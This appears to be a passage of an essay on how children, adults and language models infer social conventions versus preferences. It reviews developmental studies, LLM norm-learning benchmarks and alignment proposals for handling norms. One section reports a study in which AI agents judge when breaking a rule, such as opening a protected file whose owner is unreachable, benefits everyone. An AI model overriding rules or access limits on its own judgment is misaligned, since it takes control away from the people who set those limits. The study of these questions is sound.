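Children protested when the puppet did it differently than the adult had, even though nobody had said there was a right way to do it. The researchers counted a protest only if it treated the adult's way as the standard, as in "You should not do it this way!" They excluded three children who never corrected or helped the puppet during a warm-up, so the results describe children who were willing to speak up.

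A one-person model would have inferred that the adult likes pushing things with the long side of a tool, whereas the children inferred that everyone should do it that way. Both conclusions are wrong, because the adult was acting as if she had just made the action up. The children erred more like the artificial learners in Oldenburg and Tan's orchard, which accepted many rules that nobody was following.

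*The emergence of human prosociality*, a review of research on children, treats enforcement by an unaffected bystander as a sign that the bystander cares about the group's ways for their own sake. That may be true of three-year-olds, but it isn't always true of adults, since the wine tasters marked down a dissenter only in public.

What children see a group do also seems to affect them more than how the group reacts, according to *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, which compared the two. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* found that children changed how they behaved toward others after a brief exposure to a new place, so a system that took their behavior as evidence of fixed tastes would misread them.

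### What children make of "ought" and "like"

Children treat norms and preferences differently when someone states them in words. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. Each child chose some items and then heard an adult or another child recommend different ones, either as the conventional choice or as a personal favorite. Children gave up their own choice more often when the recommendation was presented as a convention. They did so even when the speaker was another child, so deference to adults can't explain the difference.

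Older children can apply the same distinction to their own behavior. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* describes an experiment in which German children aged six to nine decided whether to share. Those told to do as they thought they ought to were more likely to share than those told to do as they wished. The first group's choices would therefore overstate how much the children wanted to share.

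Neither experiment shows whether children can tell an arbitrary rule from one that protects something people value, but Judith Smetana's *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules* (1981) tested this. Children said that hitting would be wrong even if there were no rule against it, but that leaving a toy in the wrong place was wrong only if there was a rule. Asking whether an act would be wrong without a rule is close to asking whether another arrangement would have served as well.

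Adults don't always separate moral rules from conventions so neatly. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, found that people were much more willing to accept the whipping of a sailor on a ship 300 years ago than on a modern one, so local rules affected how they judged a harmful act. The children Smetana studied also had an obvious clue, since hitting hurts someone. Failing to bow or breaking a dress code has no victim, so a child needs another way to tell whether people care about it.

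### Copying steps that do nothing

Over-imitation is copying parts of others' behavior that neither the task nor any norm requires. A child who sees an adult tap a box before opening it will often tap it too, although the tap does nothing. One explanation is that children misunderstand how the box works. Another is that they take the tap to be part of how people open the box, as the three-year-olds did with the puppet.

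If children copy in order to avoid breaking a possible rule, they should copy less when copying has a bigger downside. Suppose a child minds the disapproval for skipping a required step 10 times as much as the effort of tapping. Tapping is then worthwhile whenever the child thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is required. If tapping took six times the effort, the chance would have to exceed 60 percent. *Rational Over-Imitation* (Keupp, Bancken and colleagues, 2016) found that preschoolers did copy fewer useless steps when those steps had a material cost.

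Children may copy a demonstration closely even when they lose marshmallows by doing so, if it presents building a tower as the goal. Adults over-imitate too, and *The Rationality of (Over)imitation* tries to reconcile this with the evidence that even infants can imitate selectively. Whether copying is sensible depends partly on how likely an unexplained step is to matter. For example, the Latin American cooks who add ash to their maize are better off because they kept that step.

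### Adults who overlook a constraint

Adults often infer an attitude from behavior even when they know that something else caused it. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) asked American students to read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimate what its writer really thought. Some students learned that the writer had chosen which side to take, and others that an instructor had assigned it. On a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favor), they gave these average estimates:

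| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

An assigned position is weak evidence of what the writer believes, but knowing about the assignment removed only half of the difference. In the students' defense, people who disagree with an assigned position may argue it badly, so a good essay is some evidence of sincerity. That could justify a small difference, though probably not one this large.

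The effect is common but not universal. In *Making Attributions for Behaviors*, Bauman and Skitka (2010) repeated the design with a representative sample of Americans, and only about half showed the effect. In *Situational Salience and Cultural Differences in the Correspondence Bias and Actor-Observer Bias*, Choi and Nisbett (1998) found it among both Koreans and Americans, but making the constraint more noticeable weakened it only among the Koreans.

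In these experiments, the researchers told people about the constraint. Nobody tells visitors to an office why its employees bow, so they have even more reason to conclude that the employees feel respect or enjoy the ceremony. People who share the convention are less likely to make this mistake about bowing, but they may make it about customs elsewhere. This matters for AI because people check what systems infer, and a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the system will not catch it.

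### A debate that shuts out rule-breakers

Language models have read a lot about familiar customs, so asking them about bowing would partly test their memory. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) therefore tested models on rules that they could not have seen in training. Three models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them, both copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, follow a secret rule. The third is a newcomer, Google's small Gemma-3 4B, which answers more accurately when it can read the others' reasoning. The other two share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message followed the rule. Otherwise, they reply "No response."

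The researchers used 48 silly rules of this kind. Some require a check mark, fewer than 30 words, or exactly two uses of the word "true". Others involve invented words, such as "plok" instead of "therefore". The newcomer can tell from the refusal that something was wrong, but not what it was. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often over the course of 50 questions.

Newcomers that had only a memory of their last ten debates stayed below 30 percent accuracy, well short of what they reached when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. They mostly failed to follow the rules even when they ran on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model from Anthropic.

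The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a separate step that rewrites the newcomer's draft to fit the community. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit gives a model examples of the members' conversations and asks it to make the draft consistent with them, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit has a model describe the rule first and then edit the draft to match the description.
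- Theory of Mind keeps a running estimate of what each member believes and expects, and revises it after every debate.
- Contrastive compares messages that followed the rule with messages that the members refused to answer.

Direct Edit did best, following the rule about 61 percent of the time on average. The model inside the module also mattered. Google's Gemma 4 31B followed the rules 69 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for Qwen3 8B and 35 percent for GPT-5-nano.

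Some results suggest that the modules were copying surface patterns rather than working out rules. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a rule to begin with the invented word "gramblix" 62 percent of the time, but followed the same rule with "zorbax" only 1.6 percent of the time. A learner that understood the first rule should have had little trouble with the second. Wynn and colleagues suggest that such differences depend on how a model breaks words into pieces and which templates it already produces easily.

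### Copying quirks along with the rule

To test whether the models could tell rules from habits, the researchers gave individual members quirks that the group didn't enforce. For instance, the community might require a lightning bolt, while one member also liked to use stars. A newcomer that understood the difference would use the lightning bolt and ignore the stars.

The models that followed the rule best also copied the most quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the rule. Modules that took refusals into account copied somewhat fewer. In one case, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt but added that every response must also contain a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, the rule required a star, but the Contrastive module inferred that it required "velmish".

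The members' conversations contained evidence against these additions. If only one member writes "velmish", the others still get answers without it, so it can't be compulsory. A learner could rule out each quirk by finding one accepted message that lacked it, which is easier than discovering the rule.

The researchers then gave copying a drawback, as Keupp and colleagues had done with children. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and told both it and its module about the limit. The members' new quirks took many words, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or laying out at least twelve numbered steps before answering. A sonnet would take roughly half the limit.

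Accuracy and rule-following both fell for nearly every combination of module and model. For Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the earlier tests, both fell by more than 50 percent. If the models had been copying quirks just in case they were required, as children may do, they should now have dropped the quirks and kept the rule. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating indiscriminately when they seemed to learn a norm.

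A fall in accuracy and rule-following is only indirect evidence that the models were still copying. Sonnets and long lists may also have made the rule harder to spot in the examples, so a model that copied neither could still have failed to learn it. The earlier experiment is better evidence of over-imitation because it measured copying directly.

### Learning a rule in a café

Hadfield also worked on *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests the same ability in a simulated café and nine other public places. For example, a newcomer has to reach a seat or the counter and then leave while several other agents move around. One of 50 hidden rules applies to everyone, such as staying out of a marked zone, moving only on even-numbered turns, queuing in a line that bends to the left, or leaving by the door assigned to one's shirt color.

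Agents are physically able to break the rule, but one that does gets a red X that everyone can see. It also loses 20 points, as much as it could gain by reaching both of its goals. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule and writes down its current guess as it goes. At least one of the other agents ignores the rule, so the newcomer can also learn from others' penalties.

The newcomer then plays new rounds with its final guess fixed. In these rounds, the shortest route always breaks the rule, and the newcomer succeeds only if it reaches both goals without breaking the rule. The table gives the success rates in the familiar café and in places the newcomer has not seen.

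| Newcomer | Familiar café | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each of 25 rules | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| A planner that ignores the rule | 0% | 0% |

Four smaller models succeeded at most 4 percent of the time. Opus 5 reached 95.7 percent of its goals in the café, so moving around was not the main obstacle. Sol improved when the researchers told it the rule, which also suggests that the hard part was discovering the rule, not obeying it.

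The human figure may overstate how well a typical person does. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 rules, about four attempts per rule, and the researchers kept only the best attempt for each rule because they just wanted to check that the tasks were solvable. If each attempt either succeeded or failed, with a 41 percent chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 88 percent of the time. Typical people could therefore have done much better than the models or about as well as Sol.

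### Learning from one's own penalties

The models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking rules and being penalized. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others penalized, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes. These are self-reports, whereas the researchers tracked the models' guesses step by step.

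In one run, Sol concluded that agents must not come near members of another group. It held this belief for 56 steps, during which it saw other agents do so 173 times without a penalty, and dropped it only when its own move was penalized. Penalties in this world are automatic, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute the belief. Even if the community had punished only one violation in ten, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would have been about 1 in 80 million.

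A learner that ignores compliance will struggle with conventions in particular, because they produce so few sanctions. Tan and Ong's participants, by contrast, revised their belief in a norm without breaking any rule themselves.

An agent that learns only from penalties can also learn to do nothing. Li and colleagues trained a simpler system by trial and error for a million steps on each rule. Without penalties, it reached nearly all its goals in the café. With penalties, it reached at most 16 percent of them and spent more than half its steps waiting.

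Fine-tuning a small language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on the task helped only a little. The researchers trained it on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. In one version, it practiced choosing permitted actions and judging whether other agents' moves broke the rule. It became much better at both, including on rules it hadn't seen. But in the full game its success rate rose only from zero to 13.7 percent (7 of 51 rounds), and its guesses still barely changed after it watched other agents. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

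### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Li and colleagues also gave Sol a version of the quirk test in which all the other agents shared a habit unrelated to the rule, such as pausing after every step or always using the same exit. Sol kept a perfect record on six of eight rules and never mistook the habit for the rule. This looks like the opposite of what Wynn and colleagues found.

One difference is that Sol is much stronger than the models Wynn and colleagues used in their modules. Wynn and colleagues' own results varied widely with the model.

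Penalties were also easier to interpret in the café, where a red X marks an agent as soon as it makes a forbidden move. In the debating community, the penalty is "No response" to a whole message, so the fault could be a missing symbol, a wrong word or the length. Members of that community also never break their own rule, so a newcomer sees no penalties except its own.

The researchers tested only eight rules, all of which Sol had already followed perfectly in every round. These rules probably had the clearest evidence, and we can conclude little from the result about rules that Sol found hard. Even then, Sol did worse on two of the eight. In one, it took the others' pauses for a custom of queuing and giving way, and missed that the rule was about a door.

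The café test also counts violations but not unnecessary habits, so an agent that copied the pauses could still receive full marks if it reached both goals without breaking a rule. Li and colleagues looked for extra rules more directly by having Sol sort every rule in the models' final guesses. Sol classified 43 percent of the rules from Opus 5, the best performer, as spurious, meaning that neither the true rule nor the instructions supported them. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left but added areas to keep clear and a required route to the exit.

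Strong models may therefore act correctly while being wrong about what a group requires. This does little harm in the café. But an assistant that shared its mistaken guesses with a new employee would be teaching rules that nobody in the office follows.

### Conventions among language models

Groups of language models can also create conventions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of models play a naming game much like the one Centola and colleagues gave to people. Each model picked names from a list and was shown only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a single name.

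Some names won more often than others, even when models with no history showed no preference between them. Suppose models start by choosing Q or M with equal probability, so half of the pairs fail to match. After a failure, models that chose M switch 60 percent of the time, and models that chose Q switch 40 percent of the time. In the next round, 55 percent of the models choose Q. The lead can then grow, because a model that meets more users of Q has more reason to choose it.

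A small difference in how the models respond to failure would produce what looks like a preference for Q in the finished group. In the same study, a committed minority of models that always used another name could also get the rest to adopt it, as Centola and colleagues' confederates had done with people.

### Testing for conventions and values

Neither the debate nor the café tests whether a model can separate a convention from what the members value. The members of both communities follow rules and pursue goals but have no other preferences. A newcomer that thought the debaters loved lightning bolts would send the same messages and get the same score as one that thought the group required them. In many of the prompts, the model also learns that there is a norm to find, so it doesn't have to work out whether the behavior comes from a rule or a taste.

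The café could be adapted to test this. Suppose everyone leaves by the left door and nobody penalizes anyone. In one version, each agent likes the left door. In the other, each wants to leave by whichever door the others use. The newcomer could watch a day when a few agents have to use the right door, then predict what an agent will do if all the others switch. The correct prediction is the left door in the first version and the right door in the second. A model that gave the same answer in both versions would be correct half the time, as would the one-person model.

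Training on human ratings can introduce the same confusion. Suppose raters in one country compare two versions of an answer and choose the one that opens with a compliment 73 percent of the time. Under the choice rule used for the drivers, the compliment has a value of 1. Raters in a second country find the compliments insincere and choose the version with one only 27 percent of the time. If 80 percent of the raters come from the first country, the version with a compliment wins 64 percent of the comparisons overall. A reward function fitted to all the ratings gives the compliment a value of 0.57, and a model trained on it learns to compliment everyone, including users in the second country.

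Recording where each rater lives would show that the two countries disagree, but not whether the raters differ in tastes or in manners. Using Krupka and Weber's method, raters could judge the same answers again, this time earning money for matching raters in the other country. Comparing those judgments with private ones would show whether raters like compliments themselves or only expect other people to.

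## What an AI system should do with a convention it has found

A system that has concluded a practice is probably a convention still has to choose whether to follow it, recommend it or help people change it. Because the conclusion could be wrong, the right choice depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Two offices merge

A company is merging an office of 60 people who bow to greet one another with an office of 40 people who shake hands. It asks an AI assistant to plan the merged office's customs. As in the earlier example, a greeting is worth 4 to a person when the other person takes it as a sign of respect, and −1 when they don't.

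An assistant that mistakes the conventions for preferences will value a bow at 4 for anyone from the first office and a handshake at 4 for anyone from the second, whatever other people do. For one round of greetings, it will score a rule that everyone should bow at 240, a rule that everyone should shake hands at 160, and letting people keep their own greeting at 400, so it will recommend the last option. But when colleagues meet at random and keep their own greetings, someone who bows gains only 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.0 on average, and someone who shakes hands gains 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, for a true total of 160. The assistant has chosen the worst option, since either single greeting would have produced 400 once people had learned it.

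The same mistake can do other damage. The assistant might teach bowing to a foreign branch where nobody understands it, or add bows to emails, where they have no use. It might also hold back a change that people want. For example, an assistant that learned from how few Saudi wives worked outside the home would not suggest such jobs to them, although most husbands in the survey approved of such work.

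The opposite mistake is to treat something that people need as a mere convention. The smaller office never holds meetings between noon and two on Fridays, while the larger one meets at any time. The assistant assumes the schedules are arbitrary and allows meetings during those hours in both offices. But 12 people from the smaller office go to Friday prayers then, and would go whatever their colleagues did.

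Suppose opening those hours is worth 1 to each of the 100 employees if the custom is only a convention. If it isn't, the 12 also lose 30 each, for a net loss of 260. An assistant that couldn't ask anyone should open the hours only if it were more than 72 percent sure that the custom was a convention. If it were 90 percent sure, opening them would gain 64 on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 260). If people answered honestly, asking everybody first would gain 85 on average, after subtracting a total of 5 for the burden of asking.

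People would also notice a clash of greetings on the first day, but they would notice the other mistake later, because the 12 might say nothing to their new colleagues and look for other jobs.

### Asking whether a rule is moral

Developmental psychology may offer a way to recognize the rules that a system should not treat as interchangeable. Smetana's study, in which preschoolers said that hitting would be wrong even without a rule, belongs to a line of research that the psychologist Elliot Turiel began in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel doubted his teacher Lawrence Kohlberg's view that young children treat all rules alike, as things adults impose and enforce with punishment.

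In Turiel's test, the experimenter describes someone breaking a rule, such as by pushing a child off a swing or wearing pajamas to school. The participant says whether it is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher or principal allowed it, whether it would be wrong in another place or time, and why. Turiel expected people to treat moral rules as holding regardless of authority and place, and to justify them by harm, injustice or rights. He expected people to treat conventional rules as local and changeable, and to justify them by custom, coordination or the threat of punishment. Many studies over the following decade found this pattern, often in children under four.

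An AI system could put the same questions to a group about its own customs. The answers would probably show that greetings are conventional, and so is the side of the road people drive on, since most people would accept a switch if the government ordered it. This would mean that the authorities can change the rule, but drivers would still have to obey it until they do.

The test works less well for rules that don't concern harm. Kelly and colleagues cite a study in which Orthodox Jewish children in the United States said that several religious rules did not depend on authority. The test might therefore protect the Friday prayers, although Turiel's theory doesn't predict that result. But they also cite a study in which children in traditional Arab villages in Israel mostly treated calling a teacher by their first name as a moral issue. A system that relied on the test there could mistake a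 form of address for a universal moral requirement.

Kelly and colleagues tested whether harm always produces the moral pattern. Earlier studies had used only schoolyard harms, even when the participants were psychopaths in prison for murder. In the new online survey, 1,635 adults each read a scenario, said whether the act was OK, and answered again after a detail changed, such as whether an authority had prohibited the act. The table shows the share who said the act was OK.

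| Act | Not prohibited | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing commando trainees in a mock interrogation | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

If judgments about harm didn't depend on authority, the two columns would match. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the test may not reveal a psychologically important distinction. Their participants were unpaid volunteers, though, and the order of the two versions affected the answers in all but three scenarios. Large majorities also rejected whipping, prisoner abuse and hair-pulling even where nobody had prohibited them. Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza later criticized the argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*.

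A system could still use Turiel's questions to find rules that deserve extra care, but it would be risky to treat every other rule as free to change. Many adults in the survey thought spanking was acceptable when the school allowed it, but their answers don't show how much it hurts the child. The cooks who add ash to maize might likewise say that a family could drop the custom, because they don't know that it prevents disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that showing people judge a rule to be moral rather than conventional doesn't show that their judgment is correct.

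### Four policies

Even a perfect test for conventions would not settle what an AI system should do with them. Recent papers propose four policies, and Matija Franklin, a researcher on AI and human behavior, worked on all of them.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each AI system follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) treats a rule as a stored agreement that a system can reconsider when circumstances change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that systems should keep up with people's values as norms change. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that systems should represent the reasons behind people's choices,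 using "thick models of value."

The papers mostly state general principles, so applying them to particular customs takes some inference. Three customs in the merged office show the differences: the greeting, a rule about paper copies, and a habit of staying late that most employees privately dislike.

### A harmless custom

Under all four policies, an assistant would go along with the greeting but not spread it elsewhere. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant avoids carrying a person's preferences from one context to another without good reason. An employee's assistant would therefore help her bow at work, but would not take her bowing as a reason to book her a vacation full of ceremonies.

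Edelman and colleagues argue that a bow is how people express respect in a particular setting, so a model that gives bowing an intrinsic reward misdescribes it. The system they want would record that the employee values showing respect and that her colleagues understand a bow as respect. If she moved to an office where people shake hands, only the first fact would still hold.

Reaching a common greeting is harder than following an existing one. Levine and colleagues suggest comparing possible agreements by multiplying the parties' gains over having no agreement. Suppose each office is one party, and without an agreement the bowing office gets 2.0 per greeting and the handshaking office gets 1.0. Suppose also that learning a new greeting reduces an office's gain by 0.5. If everyone bows, the bowing office gains 2.0 and the handshaking office gains 2.5, for a product of 5. If everyone shakes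 hands, the gains are 1.5 and 3.0, for a product of 4.5, so bowing is narrowly better by this measure.

This calculation needs the correct preferences. An assistant that thought everyone liked their own greeting for its own sake would believe that each person already got 4. It would find no agreement that made both offices better off, so it would leave the clash in place. Simulating a negotiation doesn't fix this error, because the simulated negotiators have whatever preferences the system inferred.

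### A custom that costs too much

The merged office requires three signed paper copies of every report, which takes each of the 100 employees half an hour a week. The rule dates from when clients insisted on paper, but they now accept electronic files, and any reliable record of approval would work as well. Retraining would take each employee four hours, and the time saved would make up for that in eight weeks.

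Levine and colleagues argue that a rule is a quick guide to what people would agree to, but is reliable only while the relevant facts stay the same. For example, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but every neighbor has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. A system that understood the purpose of the ban and knew about the agreement could justify an exception. In the office, once the clients changed their minds, the assistant would work out what staff and clients would agree to now, or ask them, and then propose a new rule.

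Reconsidering every rule would be slow, so Levine and colleagues want systems to weigh the benefit of a better decision against the cost of reaching it. They tested this on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when its owner can't be reached. Following the rule was right in half of the cases, and breaking it would benefit everyone in the rest. Models told to reason from rules wrote little and did badly on the cases where breaking the rule was better. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most. Models told to choose a method first came in between, usually applying rules to the easy cases and negotiating the hard ones.

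These results show that prompts can change how much effort a model spends, but they are weaker evidence of whether its judgments are good. The researchers labeled the right answers themselves, based on what a negotiation would produce, which favored models that simulated one.

Under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' policy, the assistant's response would depend on its job. An assistant that files reports would keep making the copies and might mention the cost. One that the company had asked to review its procedures could recommend dropping the copies. Neither should simply stop making them, because colleagues would reject the reports of an employee whose assistant did so.

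An assistant with a thick model of value would ask what the copies are for before recommending anything. Perhaps a lawyer in the company relies on them in disputes, or they help people see that colleagues still follow the office's rules, as silly rules may do. If the office does drop the copies, the concern of Tomašev and colleagues becomes relevant, because an assistant with a long record of an employee's choices may keep preparing them. If each update moves its record 10 percent of the way toward what she now wants, the old pattern still has about 35 percent of the weight after ten updates. If each update moved the record halfway, the old pattern would have about 0.1 percent.

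### A custom that members privately oppose

Employees in the merged office stay at their desks until the manager leaves, often at half past six. Most would rather go home at five, but each thinks the others approve of staying, which is a case of pluralistic ignorance. An assistant that inferred their preferences from attendance would start booking meetings at six.

Updating faster wouldn't help, because everyone's behavior gives the same evidence every day. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the assistant learns directly from the values a person holds, but real assistants mostly see what people do and say. The method of Levine and colleagues has a similar weakness, because simulated employees whose preferences were inferred from attendance would agree to stay late. The assistant would have to consult the real employees, which is a more resource-intensive method from the same proposal.

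Edelman and colleagues distinguish what people choose from what they care about. They point out that putting a career ahead of relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. They recommend a method that Klingefjord and colleagues developed, in which a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice.

In one example, the interviewer asked how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people first wanted it to quote the Bible against abortion. On reflection, they said that what mattered was whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted and connect the decision to her own faith. Participants then judged which considerations were wiser in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair.

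A similar interview could ask an employee what she considers when deciding whether to go home. If she thinks about whether a client still needs her, staying late reflects something she values, but if she looks to see whether the manager's light is on, she is probably responding to pressure. However, an interviewer could lead people toward the answers it expects. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models of value as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

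Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would deny that the assistant has any reason to uphold this custom merely because people follow it. They favor standards that the people affected could accept in a fair negotiation, and they warn that people's preferences can adapt to oppressive surroundings. But an assistant working for one employee would serve her badly if it booked her train for five without mentioning how her manager might react. It could tell her about the risk and let her choose.

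### Whether following norms entrenches bad ones

The argument for teaching AI systems norms rather than values assumes that people stay in charge and can keep changing the norms. Critics can object that systems that follow existing norms make those norms harder to change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that many social norms are oppressive.

Tomašev and colleagues give this objection a mathematical form. Each simulated person has a personal assistant that keeps a record of their values. At every step, the person's values move 5 percent of the way toward the values that would serve them best under current conditions (a rate the researchers call *w*), and a fraction α of the way toward the assistant's record. The record moves a fraction λ of the way toward the person's values. If conditions change by an amount *v* at each step, a person whose neighbors have no influence ends up behind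 by

*v*(α + λ) / (λ*w*).

If the assistant has no influence (α = 0), the person is 20 steps behind. With the standard settings, in which α and λ are both 0.1, the person is 40 steps behind. Raising α to 0.4 increases the lag to 100 steps. Keeping α at 0.1 and raising λ to 0.4, so that the record updates faster, reduces the lag from 40 steps to 25.

The delay grows if institutions also adjust to what people currently think. Suppose institutions close 5 percent of the gap at each step. Social conditions would then change at half their original speed with no influence from assistants, at a third with the standard settings, and at a sixth with α at 0.4. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

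The paper's equations assume that assistants pull people toward their past values, so the slowdown follows from the assumption. Whether real assistants do this, and how strongly, is an empirical question. The paper cites experiments in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views, but these show influence in general, not a pull toward the past. It also notes that resisting some social changes can be a moral necessity, and in those cases falling behind would be good.

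The proposed remedy is for the assistant to reduce its influence and update its record faster whenever its user's values fall behind the best values for current conditions. To do that, it has to measure the gap between them. The researchers set the best values in their simulation, but in an office or a country, someone would have to decide what they are, and for an arbitrary convention, several may be equally good.

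Defenders of the other policies can reply that these policies don't require systems to copy every existing norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would check whether the people affected could agree to a norm, Levine and colleagues would reconsider rules when circumstances change, and Edelman and colleagues would look for people's reasons. All three approaches give the system more to decide.

### Whether the decision belongs to the group

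An AI system that works out for itself which customs people would agree to may be making a decision that belongs to them. It could also make the same decision in thousands of places at once. Tomašev and colleagues find that when a developer gives every assistant the same set of values, distinct groups become more alike even if they have little influence on one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that building one powerful system to satisfy humanity's combined preferences would lead to "a tyranny of creator values".

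They reply that a negotiated standard needs less agreement than a complete ranking of everyone's preferences. Where one group's system hardly affects anyone else, each group can run its system in its own way. When people can't negotiate, they would let a system follow the agreement people would have made. A critic could say that this hypothetical agreement is still the system's opinion about what people want. Levine and colleagues partly answer the criticism by reserving actual negotiation for new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement.

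An assistant could also give the group the information it needs and let the group decide. In the merged office, the assistant could run an anonymous poll and report that 70 of the 100 employees would rather leave at five. This is close to what the researchers did in Riyadh, and it would probably change behavior in the office too. The manager might not want the poll, and employees who thought they were alone might not ask for one. The office could avoid both problems by agreeing, before any custom was in dispute, that a single anonymous request is enough to start a poll.

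Polls protect majorities better than minorities. If the office voted on Friday meetings, the 12 who go to prayers could lose 88 to 12. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a decision affects most, and in some cases a veto. Someone still has to identify those people, and an assistant that had mistaken the prayers for a scheduling convention would have no reason to include the 12.
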